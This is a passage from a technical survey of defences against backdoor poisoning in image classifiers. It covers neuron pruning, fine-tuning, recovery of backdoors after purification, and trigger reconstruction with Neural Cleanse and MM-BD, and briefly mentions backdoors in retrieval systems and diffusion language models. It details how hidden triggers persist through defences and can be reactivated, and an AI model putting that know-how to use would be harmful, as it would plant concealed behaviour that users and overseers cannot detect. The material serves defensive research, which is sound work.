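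| Poisoning rate | No defence | ANP | RNP | RNP, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 / 93.4 | 0.5 / 91.6 | 0.2 / 92.2 | 3.8 / 92.6 |
| 5% | 100 / 92.6 | 1.6 / 78.8 | 0.3 / 90.3 | 2.5 / 90.2 |
| 1% | 100 / 92.7 | 75.8 / 59.4 | 5.3 / 84.8 | 4.5 / 86.6 |
| 0.5% | 99.2 / 92.4 | 0 / 14.4 | 0 / 56.3 | 0.5 / 77.3 |

Both methods get steadily worse as the poisoning rate falls, whereas most data filters got worse at high rates. The ASR alone does not show this decline. At 0.5% both methods have an ASR of zero, but ANP's network has a clean accuracy of 14.4%, barely above guessing, so it fails to recognise the trigger because it barely recognises anything. The undefended ASR hardly changes from row to row, so a weaker attack cannot explain the trend.

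At a 1% poisoning rate, ANP lost a third of the network's clean accuracy and left three quarters of the backdoor's effect, so it must have pruned many useful neurons while missing the harmful ones. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because ANP ranked the neurons badly. RNP's accuracy drops at the low rates are also far larger than the two points at which it normally stops pruning, so its threshold there must have come from some other rule, possibly one that used the ASR.

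Li and colleagues conjecture that a low poisoning rate makes backdoor neurons harder to distinguish from benign ones. With few poisoned examples, training is unlikely to dedicate neurons to the trigger, and the backdoor becomes a small addition to channels that already do something else. If so, removing the backdoor should reduce clean accuracy more in a lightly poisoned network than in a heavily poisoned one, even when the defender removes the same number of neurons.

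It is equally plausible that heavier poisoning makes pruning harder. The trigger plays a larger part in training, so the backdoor may use more neurons. A defender would then have to remove more neurons as the poisoning rate rises, and a fixed quota that works at 1% would fail at 20%. Both effects could occur together, because a heavily poisoned network could have more backdoor neurons that are each easier to recognise.

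A later test, in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024), is relevant to both predictions because it set the pruning threshold to remove 30 filters from every model. Training usually shrinks weights that do not help, so a filter with large weights should matter for clean accuracy. The paper's method, MNP, treats a filter as suspect if its weights are much larger than its usefulness on clean images would explain. MNP first unlearns the clean task, much as RNP does, then trains masks with a penalty on large weights to expose such filters. A separate set of masks protects the filters most important for clean accuracy.

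The next table gives their results, as percentages, for BadNets on CIFAR-10 before and after the defence. In the all-to-all version, the trigger moves each image to the class after its own instead of to a single target. In this table, too, the row with 250 images is labelled 0.05%.

| Poisoning rate | ASR, one target | Clean accuracy, one target | ASR, all-to-all | Clean accuracy, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
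| 0.5% | 99.1 → 10.4 | 92.4 → 85.8 | 63.5 → 44.4 | 93.1 → 92.0 |
| 1% | 98.9 → 3.3 | 92.5 → 88.3 | 79.5 → 8.8 | 93.0 → 92.2 |
| 5% | 100 → 0.4 | 92.6 → 92.2 | 90.5 → 0.8 | 92.4 → 91.9 |
| 10% | 100 → 0.5 | 92.4 → 92.1 | 91.4 → 1.0 | 92.7 → 92.1 |
| 20% | 100 → 1.3 | 90.0 → 88.3 | 94.6 → 0.4 | 86.3 → 84.1 |

Pruning thirty filters was enough at a poisoning rate of 20%. This counts against the idea that heavy poisoning spreads a backdoor over many more neurons, but only for BadNets, whose trigger is a small fixed patch. Attacks with varied triggers, such as WaNet, already required pruning two or three times as many neurons at 10%, and their backdoors might spread to more neurons as the rate rises.

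At low poisoning rates, the results agree with the conjecture about hidden neurons, though not decisively. With one target, pruning 30 filters lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points at 0.5% poisoning and by 0.3 points at 10%. Either the backdoor shared filters with the clean task, or the method picked some of the wrong filters. The second explanation looks more likely in the all-to-all test at 0.5%, because pruning did little harm to clean accuracy and left most of the backdoor intact.

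Li, Jiang and Yi have evidence that the backdoor and the clean task share neurons. They removed filters one at a time from networks under six attacks and measured the loss on clean and on triggered images. Removing some filters raised both losses. They did not repeat this at different poisoning rates, which would be necessary to test the conjecture. A researcher, who has triggered images, could rank the filters by their true effect on the backdoor at each rate. If pruning in that order still lowered clean accuracy by several points at a 0.5% poisoning rate, the backdoor would be entangled with the clean task, but if accuracy barely fell, the methods used to find the neurons would be at fault.

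Comparing the methods suggests that much of the difficulty lies in identifying which neurons to prune. RNP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 5.3% on the same 1%-poisoned model where ANP failed, so ANP had missed a better set of neurons. At 0.5% poisoning, MNP lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy where RNP had lost 36, on a similar network under the same kind of attack, though MNP left a higher ASR. If the main obstacle were that the backdoor and the clean task share neurons, a better way of scoring filters should not have helped so much.

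The signal that a method relies on may be weaker at low poisoning rates. TSBD removed six attacks at rates of 5% and 10% but was less effective at 1%, and Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning changes the backdoor neurons less visibly when the attack is weak. This would also follow from the account of unlearning given above. If the attacker's shortcut is only slightly easier than an ordinary confusion between cats and dogs, raising the loss will disturb both, and the weight changes will point to a mixture of backdoor and other neurons. This could happen even with an ASR near 100%, because ASR measures how often the trigger produces the attacker's label, not by what margin.

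OTBR relies on the same weight changes but did not deteriorate in this way. Lin and colleagues tested it against BadNets at five poisoning rates on two datasets, and the table gives the percentages before and after the defence.

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Tiny ImageNet ASR | Tiny ImageNet clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.0 → 1.1 | 91.3 → 90.1 | 100 → 0.0 | 56.2 → 54.1 |
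| 5% | 88.7 → 0.3 | 92.6 → 89.3 | 99.9 → 0.0 | 56.2 → 52.9 |
| 1% | 74.7 → 0.2 | 93.1 → 89.5 | 95.0 → 0.0 | 57.2 → 48.3 |
| 0.5% | 50.1 → 0.2 | 93.8 → 91.0 | 91.3 → 2.0 | 57.4 → 55.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 → 1.2 | 93.6 → 90.8 | 33.5 → 2.2 | 57.5 → 52.3 |

The paper counts this as success at every rate, but the 0.1% result on CIFAR-10 cannot count, because the ASR was already 1.2% and there was no working backdoor to remove. The defence's only effect on that network was to lower its clean accuracy by almost three points. At 0.5% and 1% the attacks were also weaker than those used to test RNP, probably because the trigger or training differed, and a network that follows the trigger only half the time may be easier to repair.

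The results on Tiny ImageNet are harder to discount. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, OTBR reduced the ASR from 91% to 2% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. Because Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, poisoned images make up half of the target class at this rate, compared with 5% on CIFAR-10. If the strength of the sign depends on how much of the target class is poisoned, this network was not lightly poisoned. Blending with the original network may also limit the damage from pruning errors, since it partly restores any useful neurons that were removed.

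These three tables cover only the BadNets attack, whereas Wu and colleagues tested ANP and CLP against many more attacks in their benchmark, at five poisoning rates.

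## Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data

The defender can also fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on the clean defence set. Unlike pruning, this does not require working out which neurons carry the backdoor. Fine-tuning was enough to counter the backdoor in the face-recognition network in the fine-pruning experiments, but it barely weakened the backdoor in other tests. The poisoning rate seems to be one of the factors that determine how well it works.

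### Why clean examples can leave a backdoor intact

Training changes a network's weights only to lower the loss on the examples it sees. For an image x with label y, let p_c(x) be the probability that the network gives to class c, and z_c the score from which it computes that probability. The gradient of the usual classification loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c}=p_c(x)-\mathbf 1[y=c],$$

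where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network already classifies x correctly and confidently, every one of these gradients is close to zero, and so are the changes to the weights. A backdoored network classifies most clean images this way. The clean images also never contain the trigger, so nothing in their loss penalises the network's response to it.

Fine-tuning can still erase a backdoor as a side effect. The backdoor shares weights with the ordinary task, so a high learning rate may disrupt the backdoor, and clean data do not rebuild it. Augmentation may also help. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Neural Attention Distillation* that the black edges added when training images are shifted may resemble the BadNets patch. If so, the network trains on something like the trigger with correct labels.

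Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) showed in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that fine-tuning can change a backdoored network very little. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned by the Blended attack, then fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on 5% of the training images, all clean. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The gradients were tiny, the weights of the last convolutional layer hardly changed, and the neurons that responded most to the trigger changed no more than the rest.

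The network had already fitted those clean images during its original training, which helps explain the tiny gradients. Images it has never seen should produce more errors and larger gradients. However, *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) tested several kinds of clean defence set and found that existing defences purified models well only with high-quality images from the same distribution as the training data.

 

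Fine-tuning also failed to remove a backdoor from a system that retrieves documents for AI search agents. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the system still performed differently on clean and triggered queries after 5 to 30 epochs of fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, FT-SAM, computes the gradient at a nearby set of weights where the clean loss is higher. It solves

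$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon),$$

where L is the loss on the clean defence set, ρ limits the disturbance ε, and T_w is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. For each batch, the defender approximates the worst disturbance by

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\nabla L(w)}{\|T_w\nabla L(w)\|_2},$$

computes the gradient at w + ε, and uses it to update w. Each weight's disturbance is proportional to its gradient times its own square, so large weights move most. The reason for targeting them is that neurons with larger weights tended to respond more strongly to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues used sharpness-aware training on poisoned data to strengthen a backdoor before filtering, but here the data are clean and the procedure shrinks the large weights.

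At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over ten attacks to 2.5%, compared with 38.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was about 92% with both. With only 500 clean images, FT-SAM still kept the ASR below 5% for every attack, while ordinary fine-tuning left the ASR of the SSBA attack at 95%.

### Distillation from a fine-tuned teacher

Neural attention distillation (NAD), the method of Li, Lyu and colleagues, uses fine-tuning twice. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network, which becomes the teacher. The original network, the student, then trains on the same clean images while matching the teacher's attention maps, which record where in the image a layer is most active. If F_i is the activation map of channel i, the attention map is

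$$A(F)=\sum_i |F_i|^2 .$$

With F_T and F_S for the teacher's and student's activations at layer l, the student minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\ell(x,y)+\beta\sum_l\Big\|\frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2}-\frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2}\Big\|_2\Big].$$

Li and colleagues argue that summing over channels lets backdoor neurons receive a gradient even when clean images do not activate them. The derivative of |F_i|² is zero when F_i is zero, so this cannot be true of neurons that clean images do not activate at all, though it could be true of neurons they activate weakly.

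With 5% of the training data as the clean defence set, NAD reduced the average ASR of six attacks from 99% to 7%, while fine-tuning alone reduced it to 37%. Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a defender could not do directly. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level.

NAD depends heavily on its teacher. In *TARE* (2026), a study of how researchers measure the drawbacks of defences, NAD removed the backdoor from 13 of 14 models when the teacher had lost its own backdoor, but from none of them when fine-tuning had left the teacher's backdoor intact. This may explain why NAD did worse in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, where it left Blended with an ASR of 55% and SSBA with 71%. Ordinary fine-tuning had barely weakened either attack, so the teachers probably still had working backdoors.

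### Fine-tuning at different poisoning rates

Min and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning works at different poisoning rates. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, Blended, SSBA and the label-consistent attack, at rates from 0.5% to 20% (10% at most for the label-consistent attack). They compared full fine-tuning with last-layer tuning, which adjusts only the final linear classifier. They tried three learning rates for each method and looked for settings that kept clean accuracy around 92%.

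Both methods worked against the three dirty-label attacks at poisoning rates of 10% and above, and against the label-consistent attack at 5% and above. Last-layer tuning did better, keeping the ASR below 5% and losing at most 2.5 points of clean accuracy. Both methods failed at lower rates. The one apparent exception was SSBA at 0.5%, where the undefended ASR was only 50%.

The next table gives the ASR, in per cent, at the two lowest rates. The last two columns are for variants that Min and colleagues designed to test their explanation.

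| Attack and rate | No defence | Last layer only | Full fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1% | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 16.7 | 3.2 |
| BadNets, 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 79.3 | 7.4 |
| Blended, 1% | 98.1 | 99.0 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 8.5 |
| Blended, 0.5% | 92.5 | 93.7 | 76.0 | 49.8 | 6.5 |
| SSBA, 1% | 79.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 21.0 | 5.6 |
| SSBA, 0.5% | 50.2 | 51.7 | 12.7 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
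| Label-consistent, 1% | 99.2 | 100 | 94.8 | 89.9 | 65.0 |
| Label-consistent, 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.2 | 22.2 |
| Average | 89.9 | 90.9 | 74.4 | 52.6 | 15.1 |

The thresholds of 10% for dirty-label attacks and 5% for the label-consistent attack both correspond to poisoned samples making up about half of the target class. This suggests that the share matters more than the poisoning rate, but results on Tiny ImageNet do not fit that pattern. There, poisoned samples make up two thirds of the target class under BadNets at a 1% rate, yet a sharpness-aware version of fine-tuning left an ASR of 98%. That test used a large pre-trained network and a much lower learning rate, so it is only roughly comparable.

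Even at a poisoning rate of 10%, full fine-tuning does not always remove the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 at this rate, and fine-tuning left ASRs of 82% for Blended and 90% for SSBA, whereas Min and colleagues found that it worked. One difference is that Min and colleagues held their clean images out of the original training, so the network had not already fitted them. They also tried higher learning rates and used a slightly different network. *TARE* found a similar discrepancy. The same fine-tuning procedure left an average ASR of 1.5% on models backdoored with BackdoorBench's code and 36.9% on the study's own models.

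### The entanglement explanation

Min and colleagues attribute the failures at low rates to the features that the network learns. Their argument has four steps:

1. At high poisoning rates, the network gives triggered images features that lie apart from those of clean images in the target class. At low rates the two groups are entangled.
2. When they lie apart, the final classifier can stop assigning triggered images to the target class without misclassifying clean ones, so last-layer tuning is enough.
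3. When they are entangled, the classifier cannot treat them differently unless the features change.
4. Full fine-tuning is free to change the features, but on clean data it changes them too little.

The evidence for the first step is a set of t-SNE plots of the Blended attack. t-SNE draws high-dimensional features in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. At a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed their own cluster, and at 1% they mixed with the target class. Such plots can show that many triggered images have clean target-class images as near neighbours, but the two groups may still be separable, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can hide a direction that separates them. The distances between clusters are also unreliable, and the plot can change with the t-SNE settings.

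Data filtering results suggest that low poisoning rates do not always entangle the features. At a rate of 1%, Tran and colleagues' spectral filter caught nearly all the poisoned images using a single direction in feature space. They used different attacks and examined training images, so their result does not refute the plots. A more direct test would train a linear classifier to separate triggered images from clean target-class images and measure how well it does so at each rate.

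The second step also needs something more than separation. Suppose the final layer computes the target class's score as w_t · φ(x), where φ(x) are the features of image x. One step of last-layer tuning on n clean images, with learning rate η and no weight decay, changes the target score of a triggered image x′ by

$$\Delta z_t(x')=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\mathbf 1[y_i=t]-p_t(x_i)\big)\,\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x').$$

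Clean images of the target class raise this score and other clean images lower it, each in proportion to how much its features overlap with those of x′. If a triggered dog has nearly the same features as an airplane, tuning may strengthen the backdoor. This fits the table, where last-layer tuning slightly raised every ASR that was below 100%. If the triggered dog's features did not overlap with those of any clean image, the score would not change. Last-layer tuning therefore works best when triggered images share few features with the target class but do share features with other clean images.

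This may reconcile the explanation with Wang, Li and Wong (2026, *DSA*), who argue that backdoors survive fine-tuning best where clean examples are sparse, because clean data then provide little corrective signal. Wu and colleagues propose that fine-tuning may also succeed at high poisoning rates because heavily poisoned models fit their clean data less well and so receive larger gradients.

Min and colleagues tested the later steps with the two variants in the table. Both replace the final classifier with random weights. FT-init then trains the whole network, while FE-tuning freezes the random classifier and trains only the features. FE-tuning reduced the average ASR to 15.1%, compared with 74.4% for full fine-tuning and 52.6% for FT-init, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about three points. The comparison between the two variants is the most informative because both begin with the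 same large errors. FE-tuning has to correct them by changing the features, whereas FT-init can fit the new classifier to the old features. The result is good evidence that changing the features helps remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that entanglement makes the change necessary at low rates.

### Feature Shift Tuning

Feature Shift Tuning (FST) tries to force the same change while letting the classifier learn. Let θ be the weights of the feature extractor, w those of the final classifier, and w_orig the classifier's weights in the backdoored model. FST solves

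$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(f(w;\phi(\theta;x)),y)\big]+\alpha\langle w,w_{\text{orig}}\rangle\quad\text{with}\quad \|w\|_2=\|w_{\text{orig}}\|_2 .$$

The inner product ⟨w, w_orig⟩ is large when the new classifier points in the same direction as the old one, so penalising it pushes the new classifier away from the old. The features must then change too for the model to keep classifying clean images correctly. Min and colleagues use the old classifier as a stand-in for the backdoor's features because the defender has no triggered images to compute them from. The constraint fixes the norm of w, so the penalty depends only on the angle between the two sets of weights. Without it, training could lower the penalty indefinitely by making w larger in the opposite direction.

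The algorithm starts with the backdoored model's feature extractor and a classifier with random weights. For each batch of clean images, it updates the extractor using the classification loss and the classifier using the same loss plus the penalty. It then rescales the classifier to its original norm. Ten epochs are enough on CIFAR-10.

The next table compares FST with a simplified version of FT-SAM that Min and colleagues wrote before the original code was public. The figures are ASRs on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

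| Attack | FT-SAM, 0.5% | FT-SAM, 1% | FT-SAM, 5% | FST, 0.5% | FST, 1% | FST, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 43.0 | 23.7 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Blended | 29.3 | 14.6 | 40.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| SSBA | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| WaNet | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| SIG | 61.9 | 17.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Label-consistent | 84.4 | 27.9 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

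FT-SAM became less effective at lower poisoning rates against BadNets and both clean-label attacks, though not against Blended. FST's results hardly depended on the rate. After FST, the four dirty-label attacks had an ASR of at most 3.3% at poisoning rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Min and colleagues used a single value of α for each dataset, so achieving these results doesn't require knowing the attack or the rate. FST also worked with only 50 clean images, and it reduced the ASR of Adaptive-Blend from 83% to 1.4%.

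Clean accuracy fell by about one point on CIFAR-10, but by more than five on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the models were large pre-trained networks. FST was also less reliable on VGG19, whose classifier has several layers. Even after Min and colleagues extended the penalty to all these layers, SIG had an ASR of 18% at a 1% poisoning rate.

*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) describes low poisoning rates as a long-standing challenge and reports that its method, which blocks backdoor signals in the network's features, remains effective at low rates on CIFAR-10.

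### Recovery of the backdoor after purification

A network with a low attack success rate may still retain some of what it learned about the trigger. FST's penalty, for example, contains no term for the trigger. Reordering a network's feature channels and classifier weights in the same way could greatly lower the penalty without changing the function the network computes, so the backdoor would remain.

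Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, measured what remains of a backdoor after purification. They trained purified CIFAR-10 models for five more epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned, depending on the attack. They kept this number low so that a model that had never had a backdoor would not learn one. They also tested exact purification, in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with correct labels.

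All the purified models in the next table had an ASR below 5% before this retraining. The figures in every row except the first are the ASR after retraining, in per cent.

| Model | BadNets, 1% | BadNets, 5% | BadNets, 10% | SSBA, 1% | SSBA, 5% | SSBA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, before any defence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80.0 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Never backdoored | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
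| Exact purification | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 87.1 | 100 | 100 | 48.2 | 82.7 | 91.9 |
| FT-SAM | 41.7 | 100 | 100 | 55.5 | 72.2 | 81.6 |
| FST | 90.1 | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 93.9 |
| Path-aware minimization | 1.7 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Models purified with FST, the method with the most stable results before retraining, regained nearly all of their backdoor. Models that had never been backdoored did not learn the trigger from the same images, so the purified models must have retained some of the backdoor.

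Backdoors often recovered more strongly at higher poisoning rates, the reverse of the pattern for simple fine-tuning. After neuron pruning, retraining restored about 60% of SSBA's original attack success rate at a 1% poisoning rate and 93% at 10%. Blended was an exception after FT-SAM, recovering less at 10% than at 5%.

Someone who can retrain a model could also plant a new backdoor, so the experiment mainly measures how much of the original backdoor the defence left behind. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors in purified models without changing the weights. They added small computed perturbations to triggered images, which raised the attack success rate by an average of 66 percentage points.

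They explain the recovery by examining models between the backdoored weights W₀ and the purified weights W₁:

$$W(t)=(1-t)W_0+tW_1 .$$

For most defences, the backdoor began to return around halfway back to W₀. With exact purification, it stayed inactive until more than 80% of the weight came from the backdoored model. Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), therefore takes its gradients a short distance back towards the backdoored model:

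$$\min_W\ \mathbb E\Big[\ell\Big(f\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2};x\Big),y\Big)\Big].$$

PAM trains on clean images and correctly labelled images that carry a reconstructed trigger. It lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points and kept the attack success rate below 10% after retraining in nearly every test. Its step size ρ differed between attacks, although Min and colleagues suggest choosing it based on clean accuracy.

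In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that PAM is limited by how well the defender can reconstruct the trigger, especially when backdoor and clean features are entangled. They argue that removing a backdoor completely requires a training task closely aligned with the backdoor and independent of the clean task. Clean fine-tuning is poorly suited to this because it trains only on the clean task. Their method generates images that imitate the backdoor's features while preserving the original content, and they report that the attack success rate stays low after attempts to reactivate the backdoor.

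Training examples that contain the real trigger may be even more useful. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the compromised model produces cleaned versions of its own training examples, including triggered ones, and is then fine-tuned on them. The ASR stayed below 3% at poisoning rates from 10% to 50%, while it generally rose with the rate under the other defences tested. The paper suggests that a higher rate helps the method by supplying more triggered examples with harmless outputs. The experiment did not include rates below 10%, where such examples would be scarcer.

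## Reconstructing the trigger to detect and unlearn a backdoor

Pruning and fine-tuning alter a network whether or not it contains a backdoor. A defender who has downloaded a model may first want to know whether it has one, since they could then reject the model instead of repairing it. Without the training data or any triggered images, they have to test the network with their own inputs. For each class, most detectors search for a pattern that makes the network assign images to that class. If one class is much easier to reach than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. The pattern found for that class may also resemble the attacker's trigger closely enough to help unlearn the backdoor.

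### Neural Cleanse

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues searched for the smallest patch that makes a network assign every image to a given class. Making a clean network classify all dogs, trucks and frogs as airplanes normally takes a large change to each picture. But if an attacker has trained the network to do so whenever a certain 16-pixel patch is present, changing 16 pixels is enough.

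For a candidate class t, the defender looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original image x:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta .$$

The search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \mathbb E_x\big[\ell(f(x'),t)\big]+\lambda\|m\|_1 .$$

The first term is small when the patched images go to class t, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. The defender adjusts λ during the search so that at least 99% of clean images with the patch applied still go to class t. The defender then measures the size of the patch by the sum of the mask values, ‖m‖₁.

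After repeating this for every class, the defender checks whether any patch is abnormally small. The test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the patch sizes from their own median. One extreme value barely shifts it. A class with patch size s gets the anomaly index

$$A=\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}},$$

where the constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

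The sizes in this ten-class example are invented.

| Class | Patch size | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 14 | 42.5 |
| Bird | 48 | 8.5 |
| Deer | 51 | 5.5 |
| Ship | 53 | 3.5 |
| Cat | 55 | 1.5 |
| Dog | 58 | 1.5 |
| Horse | 60 | 3.5 |
| Automobile | 62 | 5.5 |
| Frog | 66 | 9.5 |
| Truck | 70 | 13.5 |

The median size is 56.5 and the median distance is 5.5, so the denominator is 5.5 × 1.4826, or about 8.2. The airplane class has an index of 42.5/8.2, or 5.2, so the defender flags it. A 42-pixel patch for that class would still have been the smallest, but its index would have been only 1.8, and the defender would have passed the model. The cut-off in this example is about 40 pixels.

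The test assumes that most classes are not targets, because otherwise a small patch would not stand out. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) planted seven triggers in a CIFAR-10 network, each with a different target class, and Neural Cleanse found none of them.

False alarms are also more common than the threshold suggests. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored. This does not follow, because the defender tests every class, and under a bell curve each clean class has about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. With ten independent classes, about one clean model in five would raise an alarm. For a face-recognition network with 1,283 people, the expected number of false alarms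 is about 29, and Wang, Yao and colleagues got 23.

The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean versions. The four models trained for the study were poisoned at rates of 10% to 20%, so these results do not show how well the method works at low rates.

### How closely the reconstruction matches the trigger

The next table compares the size of each real trigger with that of the reconstructed patch.

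| Model | Attack | Real trigger | Reconstructed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | BadNets | 16 | 12.0 |
| Road signs | BadNets | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube) | BadNets | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | BadNets | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square trigger | Trojan | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | Trojan | 3,598 | 574 |

In the BadNets models, the reconstructed patch appeared in the same place as the trigger. In the two Trojan models, it was elsewhere in the image and 6 to 11 times smaller than the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain that the Trojan attack ties the backdoor to particular neurons, which many other patterns can activate. All the reconstructed patches worked at least 97.5% of the time, so a patch can look unlike the trigger and still exploit the same backdoor.

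The search can also succeed when there is no backdoor. Ordinary networks have universal adversarial perturbations, which are patterns that cause misclassification on almost any image. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a nearly perfect "trigger" for an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10 the reconstructed pattern looked like an airplane, so it worked by supplying real features of the class.

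To remove a backdoor, the defender stamps the reconstructed patch on clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the network on them. If the patch activates the backdoor, fine-tuning weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. If the patch is instead a small picture of an airplane, the network learns to ignore small airplanes and the backdoor may remain.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, tested this repair on CIFAR-10 and gave the method the true target class, so any failure came from the reconstruction or the retraining. With 500 poisoned training images, a rate of about 1%, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.9% to 28% for BadNets but only from 98% to 93% for a single-colour patch. Clean accuracy on the BadNets models dropped by 15 points. At a 20% poisoning rate, Zeng, Chen and colleagues found that the same repair cut the ASR of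 BadNets to 8.8% and reduced accuracy by less than two points. The better result at 20% is consistent with heavier poisoning making triggers easier to reconstruct, but the two tests also used different networks and patches.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that these searches assume the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. Neural Cleanse also did poorly in *MM-BD* against a trigger that slightly brightens one pixel. It identified the target class in only 37% of models when images from all the other classes carried the trigger.

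### Detection from the margin alone

MM-BD, the method of Wang, Xiang and colleagues, makes no assumption about the form of the trigger and needs no clean images. If g_c(x) is the score that the network gives class c before converting scores to probabilities, the defender computes

$$r_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\ne c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

for every class. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to widen the gap, or margin, between class c and its nearest rival. The result need not look like anything. The defender uses 30 random starts and keeps the largest margin.

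The target class should have an unusually large margin because the network overfits to the trigger, which is the same in every poisoned image. Overfitting raises the target score and lowers all the others.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues also give an argument for a linear network. Suppose the network classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least τ. The poisoned set includes an image x from class s with a trigger v added and the label t, so

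$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot(x+v)\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad (w_s-w_t)\cdot x\ge\tau .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (w_t − w_s)·v ≥ 2τ. The trigger alone therefore shifts the difference between the two class scores by at least twice the margin required of an ordinary image.

Applying the same steps to a clean airplane image and a clean dog image shows that the difference between them also moves the scores by at least 2τ, so this bound alone does not distinguish a backdoor. But the trigger moves the scores this far with a much smaller change, so an input that exaggerates the trigger can reach a larger margin.

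To decide whether the largest margin is abnormal, the defender fits a gamma distribution H₀ to the margins of the other K − 1 classes and computes

$$p=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

A value below 0.05 counts as a detection. Unlike the threshold in Neural Cleanse, the power K − 1 adjusts for the number of classes. With ten classes, the defender has only nine values to estimate the distribution from, and MM-BD wrongly flagged 13% of clean CIFAR-10 models, compared with 43% for Neural Cleanse. MM-BD flagged no clean CIFAR-100 models. A large class can also cause a false alarm, since clean networks trained on very unbalanced data become overconfident about their largest class. Dirty-label poisoning also enlarges the target class, but MM-BD still detected an attack when all classes in the poisoned set were the same size.

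In a toy problem with three classes of 500 points, the target class had an abnormally large margin with 10 poisoned points and an even larger one with 100. The attack success rate was already 92% with 10, so the margin kept growing after the success rate had nearly reached its maximum. The results for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret.

| Poisoning rate as stated | Undefended ASR (%) | Models detected |
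|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11.3 | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65.1 | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88.3 | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94.1 | 10 of 10 |

A clean-label attack cannot poison more than 10% of CIFAR-10, so these rates are probably shares of the target class, and the highest would be 2.5% of the whole set. Detection rises with the poisoning rate, but so does the attack success rate, and the backdoor hardly worked in the nine models missed at the lowest poisoning rate.

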